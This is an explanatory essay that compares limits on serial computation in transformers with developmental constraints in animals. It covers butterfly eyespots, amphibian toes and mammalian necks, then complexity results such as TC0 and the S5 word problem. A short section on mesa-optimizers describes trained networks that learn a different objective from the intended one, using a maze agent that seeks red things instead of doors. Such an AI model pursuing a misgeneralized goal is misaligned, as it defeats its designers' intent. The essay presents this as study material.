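# Limits on serial computation in transformers compared with developmental constraints in organisms

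## What is being compared, and why does it matter for internal planning?

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all of today's large language models, produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and do a fixed number of layers of work before each token. Some computations are long chains in which every step needs the result of the one before, and a transformer can run out of layers before the chain ends. Planning several moves ahead looks like such a computation. Similarly, an organism may lack a useful trait because the way it grows from egg to adult never produces that trait, so natural selection has nothing to favour. Biologists call this a developmental constraint. The comparison bears on whether training will produce networks that plan internally, because one tempting way to predict that starts from how rarely evolution produced animals that plan.

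### What selection and training have to work with

Evolution requires organisms to produce variants and some variants to leave more offspring than others. Fusco (2001), in *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?*, groups natural selection and random drift together as forms of "sorting". Both change how common existing types are and can eliminate a type, but neither can introduce a new one. New types come from mutation, recombination and development itself, which does not produce every conceivable body equally easily. Fusco quotes the classical 1985 definition of a developmental constraint by John Maynard Smith and colleagues as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or limitation to phenotypic variability" caused by the developmental system. (A phenotype is the body and behaviour an organism has, as opposed to its genes.) Such a limit acts before selection does.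 Distinguishing it from selection against a trait takes experiments, because the trait is missing in both cases.

Training a neural network has roughly the same two parts. Engineers first fix an architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width and how they are connected. The architecture has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and each setting of the weights determines a function from inputs to outputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. However long it runs, it only moves among functions that the architecture can compute, so rewarding the network for solving a problem will not help if no setting of the weights solves it.

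### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and a language model does one for each token it produces. The network turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through its layers. In a typical layer, an attention operation works out how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and adds a mix of their contents to it, weighted by relevance. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's numbers into probabilities for the next token. Each layer works from the output of the layer below it, so information only travels upwards within a pass.

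A network's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. All positions in a layer compute at the same time, so a longer prompt adds much more parallel work but barely lengthens this chain. The chain grows slightly because attention sums over earlier positions, and that sum can be done in pairs. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, and doubling the list adds one more.

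*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on serial depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the depth is at most $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ elementary operations, where $T$ is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, this bound is 11,662, which is 340 operations, or about 3 percent, more than for a single token. The true depth could be lower, since a different arrangement of the operations might do the same work in a shorter chain. The bound also counts single additions and multiplications, and one step of planning could require a great many of those.

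Chain-of-thought and recurrence both let a model carry out a longer chain of serial steps. Chain-of-thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Each written token enters again at the bottom layer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that this text is a transformer's only route for passing results from late layers back to early ones. Recurrence feeds a network's internal state back into it, so the same weights apply repeatedly and the chain can lengthen without any text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses one such architecture, the looped transformer, which repeats part of its forward pass several times between one token and the next.

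### Planners and habits

Internal planning, as the term applies here, means comparing possible future courses of action in the network's activations before choosing one, without writing them out. (Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output, as opposed to its stored weights.)

Two people drive to the same office. One turns left at the bakery out of habit, while the other compares the routes on a mental map each morning and takes the shortest. On an ordinary day they make the same turn, so an observer couldn't tell which driver had compared routes. If a bridge on the route closed, the difference would probably show, though the first driver may also have a habit for bridge closures.

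Because behaviour can mislead in this way, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by what goes on inside it. An optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning algorithm is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training, which is itself an optimizer, produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. A trained network that plans internally and scores its plans against a represented objective is therefore a mesa-optimizer, but a mesa-optimizer need not plan, because it could search among single outputs without looking ahead.

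The worry behind the term is that training may produce a different objective from the one the engineers had in mind, because it keeps whatever objective did well on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nothing in those mazes distinguishes the two. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent that learned to seek red things will navigate competently to the furniture.

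They also use evolution as an illustration. Plants mostly run heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while humans search for good actions themselves, sometimes in pursuit of goals, such as not having children, that lower their evolutionary fitness. In a footnote they call this an evocative analogy and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An argument based on the rarity of planning among animals depends much more heavily on the same analogy.

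### The puzzle about rarity

The animal evidence for flexible planning comes mostly from great apes and corvids, the crow family. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, summarise evidence that apes pick out suitable tools and save them for later, and that corvids store food in places where they have learned they will go hungry the next morning. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They conclude that the crows planned for that specific use, but concede that two decades of work had brought no consensus on whether animals plan for specific futures.

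One task comes closer to testing whether an animal compares possible futures. An experimenter drops a reward into a forked tube, and it can come out of either opening. Four-year-old children cover both openings at once. In the original experiment great apes covered only one, as two-year-olds did, and later studies of primates gave mixed results. Hope and colleagues tried a version on twelve Asian elephants. Only one, a sixteen-year-old female called Nammei, covered both openings with any regularity, in 89 of the 299 trials she did alone. The task is a demanding test of one kind of planning, so an animal that fails it may still be able to plan in other ways.

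Planning is useful but uncommon, perhaps because it usually isn't worth having. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* argues that planning needs a larger brain, which uses more calories, and that innate rules or simple associative learning often do about as well, so we should expect only a subset of animals to plan.

Another explanation is that planning was a hard step. The idea of hard steps goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that the evolution of humans depended on one or two very unlikely transitions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives his two conditions for a hard step. It must be essential to the outcome in question, and it must be improbable in the time available. On average, a hard step would take longer than that to happen.

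Applied to machines, the argument is that evolution rarely found planners in a very long search through possible brains, even where planners would have done well, and that gradient descent also searches by small improvements, so training will rarely find planners either. A similar published argument is about human-level intelligence, and applying it to planning is an extension. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a "Hard Intelligence" scenario in which workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path of improvement leads to them, so that only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$ produces human-level intelligence. They treat this scenario as a possibility to weigh against the evidence and do not endorse it.

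Planning does not fit the label "hard step" well. Writers on hard steps usually look for events that happened only once, but according to the review *Time in mind*, corvids and great apes, whose lineages split about 320 million years ago, evolved flexible planning independently.

There is a more general problem with reading anything off the rarity, and a little algebra brings it out. Let $b$ be the share of animal lineages whose development can build a planner at all. Let $d$ be the share of those in which a planner actually turns up in the time available, and $s$ the share of those in which selection then keeps it. The share of lineages that plan is

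$$r = b \times d \times s.$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.02 (an invented figure). This establishes only that none of the three factors is below 0.02. Any one of them could be 0.02, with the other two close to 1. If $b$ is the small factor, selection may have favoured planning strongly wherever it could, and the rarity of animal planners gives no reason to expect few planners among networks that are able to plan. It gives no reason to expect many either, since $s$ might also be small.

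Similarly, a trained transformer might lack internal planning because of its fixed depth, so finding none doesn't show that training does not favour planning. If depth is the reason, a recurrent network trained the same way could plan.

### Functions a network cannot compute and functions training does not find

The factors $b$ and $d$ have counterparts in machine learning. An expressivity limit is a function that no setting of an architecture's weights can compute. A discovery limit is a function that some setting of the weights does compute but that training does not find. *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* (Braendle, Baer and Félix, 2010) makes much the same distinction for organisms, between a constraint, or absolute bias, where mutation cannot generate a phenotype, and developmental bias, where mutation generates some phenotypes more readily than others.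 Developmental bias can still be severe. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports that, in a computer model of evolving shapes, some shapes were many orders of magnitude more likely than others to appear through random mutation.

Establishing an expressivity limit takes a proof, because the claim covers every possible setting of the weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves, for example, that the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on a task caps the accuracy of any transformer that answers in one pass, however it is trained. Claims about depth also need a condition on size. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, a shallow circuit of unlimited size can compute any function by storing the right answer for every possible input, but this table grows exponentially with the size of the input. "Too serial for one forward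 pass" therefore means too serial for a network of feasible size.

A failed training run is weak evidence that a network has too few layers for a task. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested language models on a path-finding puzzle in which several branches of equal length leave a central point, and the model must name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the path link by link, and it had to do so within a single forward pass. Models trained directly on puzzles needing six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet models trained on five-step puzzles solved six-, seven- and eight-step puzzles when tested, so weights that solve the harder puzzles exist, but training directly on those puzzles did not find them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which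 rewards a model only when the whole chain is right and gives no credit for a partial strategy.

Their small transformer, trained from scratch, got stuck sooner, at four steps, and adding layers did not help. Saparov and colleagues had previously trained small transformers to handle at least fifteen steps in one pass by mixing easy puzzles with hard ones.

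## How do biologists show that development, and not selection, kept a trait from evolving?

To test whether development kept a trait from evolving, biologists can breed animals for the trait or interfere with embryos and see what grows. A few such experiments separate the effects of development from those of selection fairly well. They are weaker evidence than a proof that covers every setting of a network's weights, because biologists cannot list all the genomes an animal might have had and check that none of them builds the trait.

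### Constraints on form and constraints on adaptation

*Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (Maynard Smith et al., 1985) defines a developmental constraint as a limit on variation, or a bias in which variants arise, that is caused by development. The definition excludes cases where a variant arises as often as any other and then dies out.

Maynard Smith and colleagues also distinguished constraints by how widely they apply. Universal constraints follow from physics or mathematics and hold for every organism. A limb is a lever, so a change in its proportions that makes the foot move faster also makes it push with less force. Local constraints hold only in particular lineages, because of how those lineages develop. A lineage might escape a local constraint, but not a universal one, by evolving a different way of developing. They advised "extreme caution in claiming that such constraints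 are responsible for evolutionary trends" (quoted in *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*).

Biologists have used the word "constraint" in two senses. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin popularized it in 1979, when they attacked the habit of explaining every trait as the best that selection could achieve. They meant a limit on the power of selection. The Catalan biologist Pere Alberch and others then used the word for a limit on which variants arise in the first place, according to *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024).

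The philosopher Ron Amundson, in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), distinguishes constraint on form from constraint on adaptation. Development constrains form if it cannot produce certain shapes or rarely produces them. It constrains adaptation only if one of those shapes would have served the organism better than the shapes it has.

Amundson's example is the way leaves spiral around a stem. The spirals follow a few patterns based on the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). In one of them, the spiral makes three turns and passes five leaves before a leaf sits exactly above an earlier one. Graeme Mitchison showed in 1977 that such patterns follow mathematically if a new leaf cannot start too close to the leaves just below it or to the growing tip. In 1988 Karl Niklas simulated plants with different spirals and found that some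 caught less light than others, but that a plant could make up the loss by tilting its leaves or spacing them further apart. Niklas concluded that the spiral was not strictly a developmental constraint. Amundson replies that plants have only a few spirals open to them, which is a constraint on form, and that Niklas had shown only that it need not cost them anything. (A proof that a transformer cannot compute some function is also a result about form, and leaves open whether training would have favoured that function.)

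Researchers who study animal behaviour usually look for constraints on adaptation by calculating what an animal ought to do, noticing that it does something worse, and searching for the reason. For example, a bird that keeps taking poor food when rich food is available may be unable to see the difference. This method needs a theory of what would be best for the bird, and a mistake in the theory will look like a constraint. An embryologist who knows how a leaf or a limb grows doesn't need such a theory to work out which forms development cannot produce.

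To explain why a useful trait is missing, biologists need to know whether development could produce it and whether selection would favor it. Amundson doubts that they can often know the second. For example, all four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in the upper arm. Two might be better, but no animal with two exists to observe. Biologists can partly get around this problem by producing the missing variant, through selective breeding or by altering an animal's growth, and then measuring how well it does.

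Alberch proposed a thought experiment to test whether selection or development explains why some forms are missing from a group of animals. In it, a biologist plots every known form in the group by two measurements, and the points fall in clusters with empty space between them. The biologist then lets the animals from one cluster mate at random for many generations, with no competition and with chemicals that raise the mutation rate. The gaps should fill up if selection had kept them empty, but most should stay empty if development had. The biologist also records embryos that die, because a form that arises and dies early would otherwise be mistaken for one that never arises.

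### Butterflies with mismatched eyespots

Experiments on real animals often do the reverse and select as strongly as possible for the missing forms. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, did this with the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wings have rows of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. The eyespots vary in size and in colour composition, meaning the proportions of black and gold.

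For the colour experiment, Allen and colleagues measured 1,056 females and chose the 40 most extreme for each breeding line. They let these mate with about 50 randomly chosen males and repeated the procedure for ten generations. In some lines they selected for two eyespots that were both blacker or both golder, and in others for one that was blacker and one that was golder. They ran two replicate lines for each direction and kept unselected lines as controls. A similar experiment on size started with 2,254 females from the same laboratory stock.

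At the start, the correlation between the two eyespots was 0.42 for colour composition and 0.52 for size. Allen and colleagues also estimated the genetic correlation, which measures how far the same inherited differences affect both eyespots, at 0.68 for colour (standard error 0.15) and 0.58 for size (standard error 0.10). From these figures alone, a breeder would have expected similar results from both experiments, with the two eyespots about as hard to change independently in colour as in size.

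To compare the results, let $S_t$ be how far the selected females in generation $t$ differed from the average of their generation, and let $R$ be how far the line has moved from the controls after ten generations. Then roughly

$$R = k\,(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_{10}),$$

where $k$ is the share of the breeders' effort that shows up in the offspring. Allen and colleagues estimated $k$ separately for each eyespot in each line.

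| | Both eyespots selected in the same direction | Eyespots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.292 to 0.370 | 0.202 to 0.437 |
| Colour composition | 0.095 to 0.191 | 0.002 to 0.038 |

Selection on size soon produced butterflies with one large and one small eyespot, in combinations absent from the starting population. Selection on colour shifted the colour of both eyespots together by two to three standard deviations but produced no new mismatched pairs. In three of the four lines where the breeders tried to mismatch the colours, one eyespot showed no statistically significant response.

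The likely reason is how an eyespot grows. A small group of cells at its centre emits a chemical signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. Each eyespot has its own centre, so one signal can change without the others. Colour depends on how the surrounding cells respond. They turn black where the signal exceeds one threshold and gold where it exceeds only a lower one. Allen and colleagues argue that cells across a whole region of the wing share these thresholds, so changing them affects every eyespot there.

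They checked this by piercing the wings of pupae where no eyespot normally grows, which causes one to form. The new eyespots were golder in butterflies from the gold lines than in those from the black lines, although the breeders had selected on a different wing. Some butterflies in the starting population did have mismatched colours, but these mismatches may have come from accidents in the growth of one part of a wing. If so, the butterflies could not pass them on, and selection could not build on them.

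Allen and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other explanations. Past natural selection may have linked the colours through a different genetic mechanism, or the stock may by chance have contained rare variants for size and none for colour. New mutations also had little opportunity to appear in ten generations of 40 mothers each. The comparison with size makes the result convincing, because size responded under nearly the same conditions. When the size experiment was published in 2002, it looked like evidence that selection dominates and internal constraints matter little.

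Comparisons with other species support the developmental explanation. Within *Bicyclus*, eyespots on the same wing often differ in size but tend to share the same colour composition. In *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, Oskar Brattström and colleagues (2020) surveyed a wider group of relatives and found that eyespots on the same wing do differ in colour in one genus, *Heteropsis*. Its wing tissue responds to the signal differently from region to region. The constraint is therefore local, since at least one lineage has escaped it.

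### Which toes amphibians lose

Frogs and salamanders have both lost toes many times in their evolution, but frogs tend to lose the first toe, on the inner side of the foot, and salamanders the fourth and fifth, on the outer side. In papers from the 1980s, Alberch and Emily Gale found a simpler explanation for this difference than supposing that a missing inner toe suits frogs and a missing outer toe suits salamanders.

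Biologists treated the growing limbs of frog and salamander embryos with a drug that stops cells from dividing, which left fewer cells to form toes. According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, the frogs mostly lost the first toe and the salamanders the fourth and fifth, much as their relatives had in evolution. The loss of single toe bones also matched the evolutionary pattern, though less closely. The two groups form their toes in different orders, but *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* gives one rule for both, that the last toe to form is the first to be lost.

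The treated embryos belonged to a single generation, so selection could not have sorted them by which toe they lacked. Whatever made the drug's effects resemble the evolutionary losses must already have been in the limbs. Selection may still have shaped the order of toe formation far back in each group's history, and it may have favoured the smaller bodies or limbs that led to toe loss. *The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes Alberch's general view that selection can only act on a set of forms that development has already narrowed down.

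Development biases which toes are lost, but it does not keep the number of toes fixed. *Digits Lost or Gained?* cites a count of 62 losses of digits in 53 lineages of lizards and their relatives, and reports losses in five of the ten salamander families. When a limb shrinks, the order in which its toes grow makes some much likelier to disappear than others. Whether any salamander would have been better off losing its inner toe first is unknown, so the experiments establish a constraint on form but leave open whether the order of loss is also adaptive.

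The biologist Frietson Galis and her colleagues disagree with Alberch about how toes disappear, arguing that an embryo first makes the beginnings of a toe and then destroys them. *Why Five Fingers?* (Galis, van Alphen and Metz, 2002) attributes the stability of digit number to the harmful side effects of mutations that change it. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller answer that side effects might explain why animals seldom change their number of digits, but Alberch was asking why frogs and salamanders lose different ones. They add that a toe that starts to form and then stops may have run short of cells, as Alberch's account would predict. Cats with extra toes also fit that account, since several of the mutations responsible keep cells dividing in the area where the last digits form.

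### Seven vertebrae in the neck

Galis has made the same argument about side effects for the mammalian neck, where the evidence is much better. Nearly all mammals, even giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae, while the number varies considerably in reptiles, birds and amphibians. Mammalian development can produce other arrangements, and mammals with them arise not especially rarely.

In the usual variant, the seventh neck vertebra develops partly or wholly as a chest vertebra and grows a rib, called a cervical rib. According to *Extraordinary incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition in Late Pleistocene mammoths*, about 90 percent of humans with a cervical rib die before reproductive age. The rib itself does relatively little harm, though *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals* notes that it can press on the nerves and blood vessels of the arm. Most of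 the danger comes from major defects elsewhere in the body. *High incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition*, a study of woolly rhinoceroses, traces the rib to a genetic or environmental disturbance early in the embryo's growth, which also tends to cause these defects.

If nearly all individuals without the variant survived to breed, the surviving tenth of those with it would each need about ten times as many offspring just to keep the variant at a constant frequency. No plausible advantage of an extra or missing neck vertebra would be that large.

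Selection is therefore part of the reason the trait did not evolve, although much of that selection happens before birth and has nothing to do with predators or food. Development also contributes, because it links a change in the neck to many other changes in the body. Which of the two kept the trait from evolving depends on how one describes the trait. Development produces necks without seven normal vertebrae, which selection then removes, but it seldom produces a different number of neck vertebrae in an otherwise healthy animal.

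Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, but manatees have six and sloths have five to ten. *Breaking evolutionary and pleiotropic constraints in mammals* attributes both exceptions to weaker selection, which let animals in these lineages survive with some accompanying defects that would have killed them in others. If that is right, their embryos did not need a new way of building necks, because a changed number of vertebrae was still linked to other defects but those defects were less harmful to survival.

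*Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian 'rule of seven' cervical vertebrae* describes a competing explanation, in which the fixed number of neck vertebrae arose as a by-product when mammals evolved a muscular diaphragm. It also lists skeletal anomalies in mammals with unusual necks, including fused vertebrae, defective cartilage and asymmetric ribs. These anomalies favour the account based on linked defects, at least as an explanation of why the number stays fixed now, but the diaphragm could still explain how it came to be seven.

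### Do brain parts grow together?

An animal that would benefit from planning may need one part of its brain to be larger, but if brain parts can only grow together, it has to build and feed more of the other parts too. In *Linked Regularities in the Development and Evolution of Mammalian Brains* (1995), Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (shrews, hedgehogs and similar animals). Overall brain size predicted the size of most parts very well. The main exception was the part that deals with smell.

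Finlay and Darlington also found that mammals produce the neurons of different brain parts in nearly the same order, and that late-forming parts grow disproportionately large in large brains. The arithmetic of cell division can explain this. If the cells for an early part double five times before they become neurons, and the cells for a late part double ten times, a mutation that makes the whole schedule a fifth longer lets them double six and twelve times. The early part ends up twice as large ($2^6/2^5$) and the late part four times as large ($2^{12}/2^{10}$). One change in timing therefore enlarges the whole brain, and the neocortex grows most because it forms late. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any behavioural ability would probably enlarge the whole brain except the smell system.

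Robert Barton and Paul Harvey (2000), in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals*, drew a different conclusion from similar comparative data. After adjusting for the size of the rest of the brain, they found that the neocortex was about five times larger in primates than in insectivores. They also found that strongly connected brain structures had changed size together, independently of other structures. This is what one would expect if selection had enlarged functional systems, such as the visual system, without enlarging the rest of the brain.

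The two sets of findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Mammal brains range from about a tenth of a gram in a small shrew to over a kilogram in humans, a factor of more than ten thousand. Over such a range, total brain size can predict the size of each part very well and still allow fivefold differences at a given total size, which is a very large difference for an animal that needs more neocortex.

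Neither study is an experiment, and correlations between species cannot show what causes them. Brain parts might grow together because development links them, or because a larger part is of little use without larger partners. Barton and Harvey's exceptions rule out a strict limit, but development might still make it easier for an animal to evolve a better planning system by enlarging its whole brain than by enlarging only the parts it needs. Such a bias would make planning harder to evolve, but not impossible.

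### Is "constraint" the right word?

Isaac Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, thinks it is misleading to call development a constraint or a bias, because doing so compares it with a state in which variation arises equally in every direction. He argues that no real developmental process could produce such variation, so there is no reason to treat it as the normal case. Development generates all the variation in form that selection acts on, so it cannot also be holding back a larger stock of variants. Salazar-Ciudad would rather ask which variants each kind of development produces than whether development constrains evolution.

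Most biologists who study constraints would agree with much of this. In *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, Brigandt had already argued that constraint and evolvability, the ability to generate viable heritable variation, are two aspects of one phenomenon. For example, the way eyespots develop makes it easy for their sizes to vary separately but hard for their colours to do so, and a full account of that development would explain both.

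The better experiments also avoid the comparison that Salazar-Ciudad rejects, because they don't assume that variation should arise equally in every direction. Allen and colleagues compared colour with size in the same butterflies, and Alberch and Gale compared frogs with salamanders. Saying that development constrained eyespot colour means that mismatched colours would have been available to selection if the wing had regulated its thresholds one region at a time, and *Heteropsis* is evidence for this. Salazar-Ciudad's objection does apply to anyone who calls a trait constrained merely because it is conceivable and missing. A mammal with wheels is conceivable, but its absence is not evidence of a constraint until somebody says what sort of development would have produced it.

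### Three tests for a missing trait

Biologists can check whether development ever produces the variant. Examining only healthy adults is not enough, as the mammalian neck shows, because selection may have removed the variant before birth. The variant must also be heritable. The mismatched colours in the first generation of butterflies were visible but not heritable, so a breeder could not use them. Failure to find a variant means little unless the search was large. If a variant arises once in a million births, a sample of 1,056 animals has only about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

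Strong artificial selection can test whether a trait is missing only because natural selection never favoured it. If breeders select heavily for the trait and it still doesn't appear, lack of selection no longer explains its absence. The failure might only reflect a small or inbred population, so it is most convincing when a similar trait in the same animals responds readily to selection. Biologists have no such experiment for the necks of mammals, and the comparative studies of brains cannot replace one.

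The most informative test is to change the developmental system and see whether the trait then appears. *Heteropsis* comes close to a natural version of this test for eyespot colour. Alberch and Gale did something similar on a small scale when they used a drug to change the number of cells in a limb, which changed the number of toes. Sloths and manatees, however, seem to have evolved different numbers of neck vertebrae because selection relaxed, which is a reason to think that selection was holding the number at seven in other mammals.

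If the trait appears once development has changed, development was at least part of what had prevented it. If the trait stays missing, the result is harder to interpret, because another constraint may still prevent it or selection may never have favored it.

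## Which planning problems are too serial for one forward pass?

Computer scientists can prove theorems about every setting of a transformer's weights, whereas biologists cannot check every genome an animal might have had. In these theorems, the number of serial steps needed depends on the kind of planning problem. Finding a route across a known map takes few serial steps, even when the route is long. When actions have uncertain results, the number of steps seems to grow with how far ahead the planner looks, so a network with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few.

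### Circuits of constant depth

Computer scientists measure serial depth by describing a computation as a circuit, in which wires carry 0s and 1s through simple components called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is how many gates it contains. Its depth is the largest number of gates that any signal has to pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. If every gate takes a second to respond, the depth is the number of seconds before the answer appears, however many gates work side by side.

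A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, using these four kinds of gate. Constant depth means that the same depth limit, say 40, holds whether the input has ten bits or ten billion. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, which rules out storing the answer to every possible input.

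TC0 circuits can do a lot of computation as long as the parts don't depend on one another's results. For example, majority gates let them count, so they can add a long list of numbers in constant depth.

### From layers to circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0 in one forward pass. They assume log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each number inside the network is proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. This is enough for one position to store pointers to a few others, but too little to pack the whole input into one number. Some limit on precision is necessary, because earlier theorists had shown that transformers with infinitely precise numbers could in principle run any program. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number,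 so log precision seems a fair idealisation.

The proof uses lookup tables to replace the network with a circuit, one layer at a time. A function of $c\log_2 n$ bits, however complicated, has only $2^{c\log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can store the answer for each input and look up the right one in depth 3.

In each layer, the circuit first looks up how relevant every position is to every other (depth 3) and adds up these scores (depth $d_\oplus$, a constant). It then weights the contents of each position by its share of the total (depth 3), adds the results (depth $d_\oplus$ again), and looks up the output of the feed-forward network (depth 3). Reading the input takes another 3, so a transformer with $L$ layers fits into a circuit of depth

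$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)L.$$

No term in this formula depends on the length of the input. Training changes the tables' contents, but it cannot make the circuit deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Engineers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes all positions at once, and any equally parallel architecture would probably have similar limits. Merrill and Sabharwal call this idea speculative. They also mention that the limit could help learning by narrowing the range of functions to search during training, though they have no evidence that it does.

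A process that looks serial may still have little serial depth. Diffusion models, for example, refine their output over many steps, but *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proves that a diffusion model built on a TC0 network remains in TC0 even with infinitely many steps.

### Shuffling five cards

Lay five cards in a row, A B C D E, and follow four instructions in order:

1. Swap the cards in places 1 and 3.
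2. Swap the cards in places 3 and 4.
3. Swap the cards in places 2 and 5.
4. Swap the cards in places 1 and 4.

The row becomes C B A D E, then C B D A E, then C E D A B, and finally A E D C B. Each rearrangement is called a permutation, and working out the combined effect of a list of permutations is a word problem. The group S5 contains all 120 permutations of five objects, including the 60 in A5, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce.

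Two people could share the work. One combines the first two instructions into the single permutation 3 2 4 1 5, which means that place 1 receives the card from place 3, place 2 keeps its card, place 3 receives the card from place 4, and so on. Meanwhile, the other combines the last two instructions into 4 5 3 1 2. Combining the two results gives 1 5 4 3 2, which turns A B C D E into A E D C B in one move. The four instructions take two rounds of combining, and 1,024 would take ten with enough people.

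Ten rounds is not many, but the number still rises with the length of the list. A cleverer method could keep it constant for some lists. For example, if each instruction either flips a light switch or leaves it alone, only the number of flips matters, and majority gates can count them in constant depth. Counting isn't enough for the cards because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap before the first would give D B A C E at the halfway point instead of C B D A E.

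Order also matters with four cards, but constant depth is enough for them because the group of their permutations can be built from groups in which order does not matter. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this fails. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problems for S5 and A5 are complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to $\log n$. If a circuit family in TC0 could solve either word problem, it could be adapted to solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, both word problems lie outside TC0, and no fixed-depth transformer can solve them.

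Planners face this kind of problem whenever they check where a sequence of moves leads. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that a list of chess moves can encode any list of permutations of five objects, because twelve legal moves can swap two pieces. Working out the final position is therefore as hard as the word problem for S5, at least when the list gives only each move's starting and ending squares. A chess player who compares two long lines of play has to work out the final position of each.

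Consistent with the theoretical limit, Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers to learn lists of permutations from A5 as the lists grew longer. The same was true for another group of 60 elements, even though its word problem lies in TC0. Either transformers cannot compute everything in TC0, or training did not find the constant-depth solution.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, measured the effect for A5 more closely, by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers and recording the longest list on which each reached 95 percent accuracy. Their fitted curve for the number of layers $L$ needed for a list of length $n$ is

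$$L = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so every 4.8 extra layers doubled the length a network could handle, from about 23 permutations with 6 layers to about 310 with 24. Widening the network did much less. With 6 layers, going from 128 to 1,024 numbers per position raised the length only from about 9 to about 30. They had proved that $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough for a list of any length $n$ (the brackets mean rounding up), and the slope of 4.8 is close to the 4 in this formula. For this task, at least, training comes close to using depth as efficiently as the best construction they know.

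### Finding a route

Suppose a map has places joined by one-way links, and the goal is 16 links from the start. The obvious method marks every place one link from the start, then every place two links away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This takes 16 rounds, and each round after the first needs the result of the one before.

Path doubling finds all paths of up to 16 links in four rounds. The first round checks every possible midpoint to find all pairs of places connected by a path of at most two links. The second round joins these short paths in pairs, which gives all paths of up to four links. The third round extends the limit to eight links, and the fourth to 16.

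To write this down, let $B_r(i,j)$ be true if some path of at most $2^r$ links leads from place $i$ to place $j$. At the beginning, $B_0(i,j)$ is true if $i$ links directly to $j$ or if they are the same place. Each round then computes

$$C_{r+1}(i,k,j) = B_r(i,k) \text{ and } B_r(k,j),$$

$$B_{r+1}(i,j) = C_{r+1}(i,k,j) \text{ for at least one midpoint } k.$$

Path doubling saves time by doing far more work than step-by-step search. It looks for routes between all pairs of places, including pairs irrelevant to the journey, while step-by-step search only has to consider places it can reach from the start.

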